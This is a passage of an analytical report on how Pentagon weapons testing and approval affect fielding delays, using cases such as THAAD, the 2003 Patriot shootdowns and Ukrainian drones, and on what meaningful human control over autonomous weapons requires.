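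| Funding, scheduling or management | 72 | 63% | Three countries postponed their payments for a shared missile defence system |
| Manufacturing, software or integration | 61 | 53% | An interceptor missile had a contaminated battery |
| Trouble running the tests | 26 | 23% | Ships, targets or test units were unavailable |

The office said that delays come from faults that testing reveals, and called it "a common misperception" that testing itself causes them. It added that every programme that had trouble running its tests also had another cause of delay.

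The office was defending its own work, and some of its classifications are debatable. Gilmore had attributed the computer network's delay to the test alone, but the later studies add a second cause, a manufacturing or software problem. The share of programmes with trouble running tests rose from 12% in the first study to 23% in the second. The samples differ, but almost a quarter is too many to dismiss as a misperception.

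A larger limitation is that both studies measured delay against a programme's published schedule. A programme that planned four years of testing and finished on time would not appear in them, even if two years would have been enough. The studies are good evidence about why programmes run late, but they can't show how much sooner weapons would arrive if the Pentagon planned fewer tests. They also count the causes of delay without measuring how long each one lasted, so a fault that took five years to fix counts the same as a test range that was busy for six weeks.

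The Pentagon's acquisition office had heard complaints that testers demanded too much, and it commissioned a separate study at about the same time as Gilmore's. The study, which relied on interviews with senior leaders, similarly found no significant evidence that testers typically added unplanned cost or time.

GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) provides a more independent check. The services told GAO that 42 of 454 programmes had serious disputes with the testing office between fiscal years 2010 and 2014. GAO studied ten of the most significant disputes and judged the office's concerns valid in all ten. It found considerable actual or potential effects on cost or schedule in three, which involved a destroyer, an aircraft carrier and the F-35 fighter. Settling the destroyer and F-35 disputes added hundreds of millions of dollars. Service officials still said that the office sometimes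 asked for more testing than necessary and paid too little attention to what programmes could afford. So testers sometimes impose large costs, but not on most programmes.

### Two kinds of delay in THAAD

The history of the Terminal High Altitude Area Defense system (THAAD), which shoots down ballistic missiles, makes it possible to separate delays caused by faults from delays caused by testing. Flight tests began in 1995. Early in the programme, THAAD failed to intercept its target six times in a row, each time for a different reason. The causes included loose debris, a connector that didn't detach and a software error. Two later flights succeeded, but the Pentagon cancelled the remaining ones and stopped testing for five years while engineers redesigned the missile. Steckler reports that Lockheed, the manufacturer, told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control had caused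 the failures.

Fewer tests would have saved those five years only if the Pentagon had been willing to field a missile that kept missing. The defence secretary exempted THAAD from the usual formal milestones and requirements documents during the redesign, but that didn't save the time either.

When flight tests resumed in fiscal 2006, most went well, but the Pentagon couldn't supply enough targets. The target programme was short of money and technically difficult, and two targets failed, which prevented flight tests in 2008 and 2009. The Army formally received its first two batteries in fiscal 2012, ten years later than originally planned and two years later than planned in 2006. Testing caused part of the two-year delay, but with a better supply of targets, the Pentagon could have recovered some of that time without giving up any tests.

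Test ranges are still in short supply. The testing office's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (DOT&E, March 2026) calls for investment in ranges where many unmanned systems can operate safely with enough radio spectrum, and in simulated ranges for autonomous systems. If the Army's drone has to wait months for a range, the Pentagon could shorten the delay by building more ranges instead of requiring fewer test flights.

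### Weapons that didn't wait for their tests

A missed testing milestone doesn't always keep a weapon from the troops. In the 2014 study, the milestone was usually the decision to begin full-rate production, and the services can often buy and deploy a weapon before then. That decision came more than seven years late for the MQ-9 Reaper drone, but DOT&E noted that the delay didn't affect deliveries. The Army kept buying Patriot PAC-3 missiles for more than a decade without such a decision. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) reported that the Air Force decided in April 2026 to start producing the T-7 training aircraft, though most of its developmental testing will run until April 2028.

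These early deployments offer some evidence on whether less testing brings usable weapons sooner. In March 2008, the defence secretary ordered the Army to rush the Gray Eagle, an armed surveillance drone, into service. Early units deployed in July 2009 and September 2010, well before the main operational test in 2012. Testers ran trials during the units' pre-deployment training, so the testing added no time to the schedule. The drones fell short of the full requirements, but they performed in the field much as they had in the tests. Troops got a useful drone years early, and commanders had some idea of what it could do.

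The Army had less success with Spider, a networked munition for use against people. Developmental testers had focused on technical requirements, not on whether soldiers could work the system. In operational tests, soldiers couldn't operate or maintain it, and full-rate production slipped seven years. In 2009 the Army sent 66 systems to troops anyway, but DOT&E found reports of only limited use. DOT&E didn't explain why, though Spider had again proved ineffective in a test that March. Spider passed in November 2012, after engineers upgraded the software and the Army improved the training.

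Weak testing can also delay fielding. The Pentagon's database for identifying people by biometric data went ten years without an independent operational test. Starting in 2010, officials tried four times to install a new version, and each time they had to go back to the old one. DOT&E blamed several causes, including developmental tests that were not realistic or rigorous enough. The programme ran more than four years late.

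The Navy had a similar experience with its Remote Minehunting System, an unmanned vehicle that towed a sonar. The Navy concluded that it had begun sea trials too early because measurements from shore-based tests made the vehicle look more mature than it was. In 2015 the system averaged less than 20 hours between serious failures. The requirement was 75 hours, which the Navy had already lowered from 150. The Navy cancelled the programme in 2016, when full-rate production was nearly 12 years behind schedule.

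### Replicator and LUCAS

The Replicator Initiative is more relevant to the Army's drone because it was meant to buy cheap autonomous systems quickly. The Pentagon launched it in 2023 and promised several thousand systems within 18 to 24 months. By August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, loitering munitions that cost about $100,000 each.

Two officials who had worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a major cause. The initiative had no budget of its own and drew its money from the services, which required it to use their existing contracts. A committee from the services chose the aircraft, and some of its members may have lacked the technical expertise to choose well. Separate offices then managed the Switchblade aircraft and its munition. Steckler also blames weak American manufacturing.

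Testing is not among these causes, and less of it would not have helped factories build the drones they couldn't produce. If anything, Replicator suffered from too little testing, because limited early trials had left the Switchblade vulnerable to jamming in Ukraine.

The Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS) reached combat much faster. SpektreWorks, which may have had as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025, and the drone was flying in the war with Iran less than a year later. So the Pentagon can field a new attack drone in under a year without first abolishing its testing rules.

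But LUCAS had an important advantage, because its makers reverse-engineered it from the Iranian Shahed, a drone that had already flown many missions in Ukraine and the Middle East. A drone that picks its own targets with a new classifier would have no such record. Steckler also doesn't say how much testing LUCAS went through, so its quick fielding could reflect brief testing, an easy design or good contracting.

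### What Ukraine's two weeks can show

Ukraine provides the strongest evidence that approval itself can delay fielding. Before 2022, testing and approving an unmanned system there took an average of one to two years. Ukraine has since cut this to as little as two weeks.

The comparison exaggerates the typical saving because it sets an average against a best case. The war also brought other changes, including new money, more manufacturers and soldiers who demanded the drones. Still, the old process probably contained some nonessential work, or a two-week approval would not have been possible.

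Ukraine also moved some of the testing to the front. A soldier told Steckler that if a new system goes wrong, "we simply stop using it". That works when the drone is cheap, replacements are plentiful and a pilot is flying it, since a failure usually means losing one drone and missing one target. The same method would be more dangerous with the Army's drone, because soldiers might learn about a fault only after the drone had attacked a bus. Steckler also notes that Ukraine has not adopted fully autonomous systems at scale, so its two-week approvals don't show how long approving such weapons would take.

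### Changing when testing happens

GAO agrees with the testing office that tests mostly expose problems that began earlier. Its *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) compares testing to the "canary in the coal mine". Programmes start with unrealistic plans, including optimistic assumptions about how the weapon will do in tests. When the weapon does worse than assumed, the programme can't keep to its plan, and people blame the test.

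GAO faults the Pentagon's current testing as reactive because it shows troops what is wrong with a weapon but comes too late to speed up development much. If the Army's testers had helped plan the drone programme, they might have asked for pictures of tractors before engineers trained the classifier. When testers arrive at the end, the Army has to pay for retraining and another round of flights.

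The Pentagon's rules for software and urgent purchases contained some elements of the leading practices that GAO recommends, such as early involvement of testers and regular feedback from users. The rules for the two purchasing routes that account for most weapons spending largely did not, and neither did planning documents from the weapon programmes that GAO examined. GAO made 13 recommendations, of which the department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

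In June 2025, GAO found that 79 major weapons programmes expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first usable capability, up from 10 years for 82 programmes in 2019. The Pentagon had rewritten its buying rules in 2020 to emphasise speed. The two groups of programmes aren't identical, so the rise doesn't prove that the new rules failed. According to Breaking Defense, the single overarching recommendation in GAO's 2026 review was that programmes should start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately. Programmes make those decisions years before operational testing.

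Hegseth issued a broader order on weapons buying in November 2025. It directs the department to modernise its test facilities and make testing more adaptable, both of which fit GAO's advice. It also directs the department to reduce oversight of tests and streamline test requirements, which might remove duplicate work or the people who notice that a test was too easy. GAO had already sent the department its draft report and didn't assess the order's likely effects.

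### How long do autonomous weapons reviews take?

The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published how long senior reviews under Directive 3000.09 take, how many weapons have gone through them, or whether officials have ever refused one. Without that information, nobody outside the department can check whether the reviews delay autonomous weapons or whether they have ever stopped a bad one.

Even a published count of refusals would be hard to interpret. A count of zero could mean that the review is a formality, or that the services fix weak proposals before submitting them. Some services might also have avoided proposing autonomous weapons because they expected a long review, and those cases would leave no record. It would be more useful to know when each weapon was submitted, when officials decided, and what changes they required.

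How much a delay matters also depends on the weapon. A six-month review would hardly matter for a 12-year programme, especially if engineers kept working during the review, but it would matter a great deal for a drone whose software had to keep up with an enemy who adapts every few weeks.

The evidence of delay is better for other kinds of review. Patt and Greenwalt calculated that the old requirements process took more than 800 days, and it came before most testing. Speeding up that stage would save far more time than cutting the six weeks of flights in the Army example.

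### The cut to the testing office

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts to the Pentagon testing office that Steckler puts at nearly 74% of its staff and 80% of its budget. GAO gives no percentages, but says the order required the office to cut civilian jobs and eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law. The administration later proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, which is less than 80% but may start from a different baseline. Steckler's percentages are therefore reported figures for the order, not measurements of what the office eventually lost.

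If oversight by this office had been a major cause of delay, programmes should have begun to speed up after the cut, but it is too early to tell whether they have. The office's March 2026 report covers the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2025, only about four months after the order. Weapons programmes also last so long that a few months of faster approvals would barely affect their average length.

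The report shows that the office rarely blocked a test plan outright. During the year, it approved 28 overall test strategies and 87 individual test plans, and rejected one of each, both for lack of resources to check that simulations matched reality. But it commonly attached conditions to its approvals, and meeting those can take time. The report doesn't give the number of days programmes waited for a decision.

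The quality of the tests had not clearly changed. The office judged 16 of 26 sets of tests adequate, six partly adequate and four inadequate, and called these results comparable to those of the previous nine years. It found four of 11 systems effective in combat conditions, or 36%, compared with 53% over those nine years. With so few systems, a result that low would happen by chance about one time in five even if weapons were as good as before.

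In ten of its 28 reports on individual systems, the office had too little data from early fielding and early tests to judge fully whether the system was effective, reliable or able to survive an attack. Such gaps may become more common as the services field weapons earlier, though the report gives no comparable figure for previous years.

DOT&E was overseeing 173 systems at the end of September 2025, compared with about 315 programmes a year in the early 2010s, according to GAO for the earlier figure. Part of the difference arose because the office merged some entries during its latest review of the list, but fewer programmes now need its approval for their test plans. Those still on the list might wait longer than before, because the law still requires the office to approve their plans and it has fewer people to read them. DOT&E plans to study how recent reductions in testing staff have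 affected the Pentagon's expertise. It will also need to measure waiting times to find out whether the reductions made anything faster.

### Treating delay as a risk

Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum of September 2026 treats delay as an operational risk and sets more specific rules to reduce it. Officials who refuse a request to use a counter-drone system must give their reasons in writing to the task force that coordinates defences against drones. If officials don't act on a request within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office. The corrected version, dated 5 November, requires officials to record delays and refusals as a "risk of inaction", Vincent reported.

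The memorandum does not abolish testing. The department's release, reposted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, lists four barriers: permission to operate equipment, permission to use radio frequencies, weapons safety reviews and legal reviews. The department wants to cut the time needed for permission to operate "tested and validated systems" from months to days or weeks. This suggests the department believes that finished, tested equipment has been waiting months for permission. If so, the delay comes from review, and the department can reduce it without cutting tests.

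Two of the new rules make better use of test results. Officials can give interim or conditional approval when tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable, so a base under threat doesn't have to wait for the final documents. According to ExecutiveGov, they must also use existing results and approvals from other services or agencies. That should save time when two bases want the same jammer for the same purpose. But officials still need to check whether the surroundings are similar, because a jammer that is safe at a remote desert base could cause trouble beside a civilian airport.

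The incentives, however, favor approval. An official who refuses a request has to sign an explanation and send it to the task force, and one who waits too long will come to the attention of Hegseth's office. The department's release mentions no equivalent duty for an official who approves a system that later fails. A cautious official may therefore approve a doubtful system to avoid trouble. Requiring a short written reason for every decision would make this less likely and add little delay.

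There is no public evidence yet that the memorandum has shortened approvals or caused accidents. The department gave itself 30 days, until about the end of October, to set up the single process for permission to operate. It doesn't appear to have said publicly whether it met that deadline. The results also may not apply well to weapons like the Army's drone, because many counter-drone systems defend a fixed site or jam a signal, and Directive 3000.09 exempts several weapons of that kind from senior review.

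If officials log every delay and refusal, the Pentagon could still use the new records to see which approvals take longest and whether waiting times fall. It would need similar records of malfunctions and mistaken engagements to find out whether faster approval had led it to field more faulty systems.

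## What goes wrong when weapons are fielded with little testing?

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. British and American inquiries examined both incidents, and an Army psychologist spent years studying the causes, so the shootdowns are among the best-documented mistakes involving a highly automated weapon. The Patriot had been in service for about 20 years, and exercises since the 1980s had shown that its crews might fire on friendly aircraft, so it was not an untested weapon rushed into use.

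### How the Patriots shot down a Tornado

The Patriot's radar tracks objects in the sky, its software classifies them, and a small crew in a van watches the results. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon in the Pentagon's terms. In *Patriot Wars*, the Army psychologist John Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft, where objects are easier to misidentify.

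In Iraq, the Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none of them did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, or more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

In the early hours of 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. On the crew's screen, it appeared to be flying straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply, and fired in self-defence.

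The British board of inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found faults on both sides. The Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq might have, and were so broad that a descending jet met them. The Tornado's transponder had failed, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit didn't display. A second, unencrypted identification code might have saved the aircraft, but the battery didn't have the codes loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture.

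The crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system, and had practised on generic threats instead of false alarms. If they had waited, the Tornado would probably have changed course enough for the software to reclassify it. According to the British board, the crew had about a minute to decide, which might have been long enough to ask the neighbouring battery what it could see. But Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at less than ten seconds.

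The American inquiry reached a narrower conclusion than the British board. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command blamed the transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The crew did follow them, but the British board counted those procedures and rules among the causes.

### The F/A-18

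Two days after the Tornado was lost, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the jet, but nobody died. Commanders had meanwhile told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby so that someone would check again before a launch.

According to Hawley, radar interference on 2 April produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", apparently meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. As its missile approached the false target's expected position, the missile's seeker searched for something to hit and found a US Navy F/A-18. The missile killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

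Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). It said that two batteries and the command centre each mistook the jet itself for a missile and took the others' agreement as confirmation. The centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. The accounts disagree about whether anyone meant to fire, since in Hawley's the new safeguard turned an order to prepare into an order to shoot.

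### What earlier tests had shown

In a 1988 exercise called Green Flag, the military simulated a battle in which jamming had knocked out radios and identification signals. When friendly jets strayed into their zones, Patriot missile batteries "fired on" them 50% of the time, compared with 6% when identification worked, according to UPI (2003). A 1993 test in crowded airspace again produced unacceptable levels of simulated fratricide, or killing one's own side.

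In a simulation presented in 1995, friendly aircraft strayed from their expected paths for 30 to 79 seconds and hostile ones for at least 90. When crews waited 60 seconds before firing, the likelihood of fratricide fell by 86% and no additional hostile aircraft got through. But this delay suits targets that the software has classified as aircraft. In 2003 the software classified both tracks as missiles, and crews can rarely wait a minute before firing at an incoming missile.

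Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon testing office, asked why the Patriots were targeting aircraft at all, since no Iraqi aircraft took off during the war. A ban on shooting at aircraft wouldn't have been enough to prevent this.

Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had also shown the software misclassifying tracks. Developers didn't fully fix the problem, and instructors didn't teach crews about it. The Army assumed that operators would compensate, but nobody tested whether they could. The Defense Science Board found that the electronic identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a robust fix.

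The exercises were a much better way to find this weakness than counting safe flights would have been. Green Flag exposed it because its planners deliberately took away the identification signal. Two aircraft lost in 41,000 sorties is a rate of one in 20,500. Ruling out a failure rate that low with 95% confidence would have taken about 61,000 sorties without a mistake, more than the coalition flew in the whole campaign.

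Nobody acted on the results. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software accidents by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, attributes this to the order in which the Pentagon develops software. Operators try it only near the end, when changing the basic design costs too much. This explains a single upgrade well but is less convincing for the whole period from 1988 to 2003, when the Army upgraded the Patriot several times and could have started earlier on the next version.

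Another explanation, from Hawley, is that the Army handled equipment failures better than crew failures. A programme manager whose equipment failed a test had to submit a plan to repair it. If the crews failed, evaluators could tell the training commands but couldn't require a plan. People therefore labelled awkward results "training issues" and left them for later. By contrast, when the newest Patriot's radar failed at 2.4 times the expected rate in a 1999 test, the programme brought the problem under control.

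The same thing nearly happened again after the war. In a test of new software meant to correct the problems seen in Iraq, simulated fratricides were still "all-too-frequent", but Hawley's team came under enormous pressure to support releasing the software on the promise that it would be fixed later. The Army has since added more oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the system. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

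An earlier Patriot failure had a simpler cause: the system's computer tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran. In 1991 a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. According to Ding, specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. A trial that ran the system for as long as troops did would have shown them they were wrong.

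### The South African gun

On 12 October 2007, a twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured about 15 more at a training centre in Lohatla, South Africa. Early reports suggested a software fault. MountainRunner's *Robot kills 9, injuries 14* quoted speculation that the defence force had taken shortcuts when it qualified upgrades to the gun, because money for such programmes arrived one year at a time.

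The official findings don't support this. A board of inquiry found a mechanical failure involving the gun's traverse, the mechanism that turns it sideways (Semono, 2008, *Lekota*). The board and the police both ruled out software and negligence (Engelbrecht, 2008, *Software acquitted*). The accident is therefore poor evidence about autonomous weapons, even though the gun was computerised.

The Lohatla gun accident is relevant to testing after repairs. The Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports that technicians had just finished working on the gun and that it was the soldiers' first day using live ammunition. Turning the repaired gun through its full range of motion without ammunition might have revealed the fault. The published findings don't settle this, and Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report* carried an opposition party's later demand that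 the government publish the full report. An operator with a stop button would have been little help, because the burst lasted an eighth of a second.

### Switchblade, drone boats and older weapons

The Switchblade did badly in Ukraine because its limited early trials hadn't prepared it for Russian jamming. Russia was known to use jamming before 2022, so a trial against strong jamming would plausibly have exposed the weakness, though it wouldn't have predicted every later change in Russian methods. There doesn't appear to be a public count of how many Switchblades failed because of jamming, so nobody outside the armed forces and the manufacturer can say how serious the problem was.

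Some American companies have since done better by developing their weapons at the front. Steckler cites firms backed by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, whose drones have flown thousands of missions there.

American drone boats have also failed, but in trials. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one boat had stalled during a Navy test off California and another had then hit it and vaulted over its deck. In an earlier test, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat pulling it, throwing the captain into the water. The Wall Street Journal reported later that year that a ground test had damaged the engine of Anduril's Fury, an unmanned fighter.

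These incidents do suggest that the technology is immature. An executive at a company that builds unmanned ships told Steckler that the ships still detect whales and pods of dolphins less well than people do, because there is little data to train them on. But the collision off California also shows why testing is useful, since the Navy learned that one boat could run into another before it had sent a fleet of them into a crowded strait.

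The Army changed the gunpowder for the M-16 rifle after its early trials, then sent large numbers of the rifles to Vietnam with too few cleaning kits. Many jammed in combat, and a congressional subcommittee concluded in 1967 that the new powder was a major cause. Tests in which ordinary soldiers fired the rifle with that powder in dirty conditions would very probably have revealed the problem.

Nobody had properly measured the risk that soldiers took with the M-16, but testing of the B-29 bomber did reveal its main danger, which was that its engines overheated and caught fire. A prototype crashed in Seattle in 1943 after an engine fire, killing everyone aboard. The Army Air Forces sent the bomber to war in 1944 before engineers had fixed the problem. Crews died as a result, but their commanders knew about the fault when they made the decision, and the bomber arrived in time to be used.

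### Which errors can testing find?

The cases suggest a rough classification. The examples are the ones described above, apart from the last.

| Source of the error | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The Patriot's criteria for missiles also fitted a jet | Flying friendly aircraft past it with their transponders off |
| Untested conditions | The Patriot's computer lost precision over time | Running it for as long as troops would |
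| Interface or procedure | An order to get ready launched a missile | Rehearsals with ordinary crews under time pressure |
| Repair or wear | The South African gun's traverse failed | Inspection and a trial without ammunition |
| The enemy | Russia jammed the Switchblade | Red-teaming, repeated as the enemy adapts |
| Intelligence | The weapon hits the intended building, but the building is now a school | Nothing in a test of the weapon alone |

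Ordinary testing can find the first four if it resembles real use, but often it doesn't. In the Army's test of the corrected Patriot software, the crews hadn't learned the system well enough, so testers rewrote events to work around this. Hawley calls the result of such a test "hollow", because nobody can tell whether the software or the poor training caused a mistake. Asking users early takes fewer resources. According to Ding, the Navy surveyed its crews about the touch-screen steering on the destroyer USS John S. McCain only after the ship hit a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors, and learned that the crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

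Some interactions are hard to foresee even with good testers. When Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile tracks. Ding considers this relatively unpredictable. A large exercise with many batteries might have produced the false tracks by chance. No peacetime test could have covered the order to bring the launchers to ready, because commanders had invented the standby procedure only days before, but an hour's rehearsal with the batteries in automatic mode might have covered it.

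To find errors that depend on what an enemy does, testers need someone to play the enemy, and the results go out of date. Schmidt and Guertin, who have both directed the Pentagon's testing office, concede in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* (2026) that "no test fully anticipates a wily opponent". They conclude that designers should also make weapons easy to change when the enemy does something new. For the Switchblade, that would have meant testing it against known jammers before the war and giving engineers a quick way to change its navigation and radio links.

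Testing a weapon doesn't reveal errors in the intelligence used to aim it. If an analyst enters the coordinates of a building that has since become a school, a missile that hits those coordinates has worked as designed. According to press reports, outdated intelligence was one cause of the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Testers can still examine the targeting system, for example by planting old records in an exercise to see whether the software or its users notice, but they can't know in advance which real records will be wrong.

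### When units can simply stop using a weapon

Ukraine's practice of abandoning drone models that fail in combat is the best argument for fielding weapons with little testing. Most small attack drones there cost less than $1,000, and one Ukrainian company sells AI guidance modules for $300, so a unit can afford to lose several drones while it finds out whether a new model works well.

A low price isn't enough, however. The unit also needs a pilot who can see the failure on a screen and tell the manufacturer what happened, and it needs other weapons to use in the meantime. An army that had replaced all its artillery with one new type of drone couldn't stop using it as easily.

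The fault also has to be common for crews to find it quickly in use. If a drone loses its signal on half its flights, crews will notice within a day or two. A fault like the Patriot's, which destroyed one aircraft in about 20,500 sorties, can stay hidden through years of successful use, and that success makes crews trust the system more.

Schmidt and Guertin (2025), in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, want front-line units to test updates too, but in a "controlled and reversible" way and alongside proven systems. An army can withdraw a faulty software update, but it can't undo a missile strike on a friendly aircraft. For the Army's hypothetical tank-hunting drone, which normally flies out of contact, a controlled trial might mean keeping a pilot in contact for the first few hundred flights and limiting the software to recommending targets.

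### The errors and deaths nobody records

These cases are a biased sample. Crashes often lead to a formal inquiry, while an error caught in testing usually gets no more than a line in a test report, and a rushed weapon that works well gets little investigation. The cases therefore can't show how often testing prevents accidents, or how often a weapon fielded with little testing works well.

Deaths caused by waiting are even harder to see. According to Steckler, senior Ukrainians at first resisted small attack drones, and later drones guided by fibre-optic cable, because they seemed too low-tech. This gave Russia an early advantage. Some Ukrainian soldiers presumably died because of the delay, but any record of their deaths would list Russian fire as the cause. The leaders' opinions caused this delay, but a slow test programme could have had the same effect.

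Requiring human authorisation can also lead to deaths, as nearly happened with the Patriot. After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that this was often impractical against ballistic missiles, because there was too little time to ask. The Patriots shot down no more friendly aircraft, and by luck Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. If one had hit a barracks while a crew waited for permission, the restriction would have caused deaths that would probably have been blamed only on the missile.

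## What does meaningful human control over lethal force require?

The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 itself decided to fire. But the crew had a minute at most, couldn't see the wider air picture, and didn't know that its software could mistake a descending jet for a missile. A person can therefore approve every shot and still have little control over whom the weapon kills. Supporters of "meaningful human control" want people to understand, direct and be able to limit or stop a weapon's use of force. No treaty defines the phrase, and campaigners, philosophers and governments disagree over what it requires, especially over whether people must exercise control during an attack or can do so before it begins.

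### Limits on targets, area and time

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest, according to A News. It is concerned about weapons whose operators may not know precisely what, when or where they will strike. The coalition says a key component of meaningful human control is an adequate understanding of a system's effects, which depends partly on the system being predictable and reliable, so by its account control depends on testing.

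Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the UN expert group in Geneva, lists more detailed requirements. A responsible chain of command must oversee the weapon. Commanders must restrict its target types, search area, running time and number of attacks. Only a human may change its targets or mission, and someone must be able to deactivate it.

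The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, supports similar measures. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the same meeting, the ICRC holds that people must be able to anticipate, direct and limit a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but that the law doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. By this reasoning, losing radio contact doesn't by itself put the Army's tank-hunting drone outside human control, because its crew could limit its effects before launch by choosing a small square, a short search and a single type of vehicle.

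A smaller search area makes each attack safer only if someone has good information about where the enemy is. The detector with a 0.1% false-alarm rate gave 95 correct alerts and about ten false ones among 10,000 objects, so 91% of its alerts were correct. Suppose the Army cuts the search area to a tenth. If the vehicles are spread evenly, the drone gives only about one false alert, but correct alerts also fall to a tenth, so the share that are correct stays at 91%. If the Army knows that all 100 military vehicles are inside the smaller area, that share rises to 99%. The share matters more than the total number of false alerts for a drone that dives on the first thing it recognises.

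The ICRC (2026) also proposed banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and restricting the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks. A farmhouse is a military objective only while the enemy is using it, and may no longer be one by the time a drone arrives. The Army's drone would probably satisfy both rules because it targets vehicles, though the people inside them would die too.

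The ICRC acknowledged that these measures set no maximum area or search time, so commanders would still have to decide how large an area is too large.

### Human reasons and a responsible person

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven adapt a theory of moral responsibility from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that a person controls an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to people and machines working together, and arrive at two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

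Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Suppose a drone's crew want to stop an armoured advance, but would call off the attack if the enemy surrendered. If the drone recognises hulls and turrets but not white flags, it would attack anyway, and so fail to respond to the crew's reason to stop.

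Tracing means being able to link an outcome to at least one person involved in designing or using the system. That person must understand what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

Neither condition requires anyone to watch the weapon, and a crew with a stop button could still fail both. The Patriot's software reacted to the Tornado's descent but not to what mattered most to the people using it, that the aircraft was friendly. Developers knew that the software misclassified tracks, but the crew deciding whether to fire did not. It is hard to find anyone in that chain who both understood the fault and could act on it that night.

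The account explains failures like this well, but it is less useful to an army deciding what to buy because it doesn't specify how many reasons a weapon must respond to, or whose reasons count when a commander and a designer disagree. No weapon will recognise every reason to hold fire. A commander can partly make up for this by using the weapon where those reasons are unlikely to arise, such as an empty stretch of desert, so the philosophers' conditions also support limits on the area and time in which it operates.

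### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

In a 2016 statement to the United Nations, American diplomats said the United States had deliberately kept its standard vague because the right level of human judgment changes with the weapon's environment, according to Just Security. That level also depends on the weapon's function, the time available and the ways the weapon might fail. A Phalanx crew on the open sea might only have to decide when to switch the gun on, while a drone over a town might need a person to approve each target.

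A commander can exercise careful judgment in launching a drone that nobody can then recall, so judgment isn't the same as control. The American standard allows such a launch in principle, as does the ICRC's idea of controlling effects. But the ICRC considers limits on targets, area and time a minimum for every autonomous weapon, whereas the American wording alone doesn't commit a commander to any particular limit.

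Flexibility makes sense for a policy that covers everything from ship defences to drones, but it gives reviewers little basis for refusing a weapon because nobody can say in advance what would fall below the standard. Just Security calls "meaningful human control" equally ambiguous. The phrase is ambiguous on its own, but the lists that campaigners and the ICRC attach to it are less so.

### Six practical requirements

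Definitions of meaningful human control tend to overlap. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) takes four common elements from earlier surveys. Operators need training and clear information. They also need a way to intervene and enough time to use it. Engineers must design and test the weapon so that it behaves predictably. A system of accountability must cover the weapon from design to retirement.

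For a unit in the field, these elements and the limits described above amount to six requirements. The table compares them with the Arms Control Association's summary of the control functions in the Senate's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027. The details for the Army's drone are invented.

| Requirement | What it might mean for the Army's drone | Closest match in the Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the target and surroundings | A picture of the square less than ten minutes old, with friendly troops and civilian traffic marked | Adequate monitoring data for the people in control |
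| Understanding of the weapon | The crew know that it mistakes tractors for tanks in thick smoke | No function listed |
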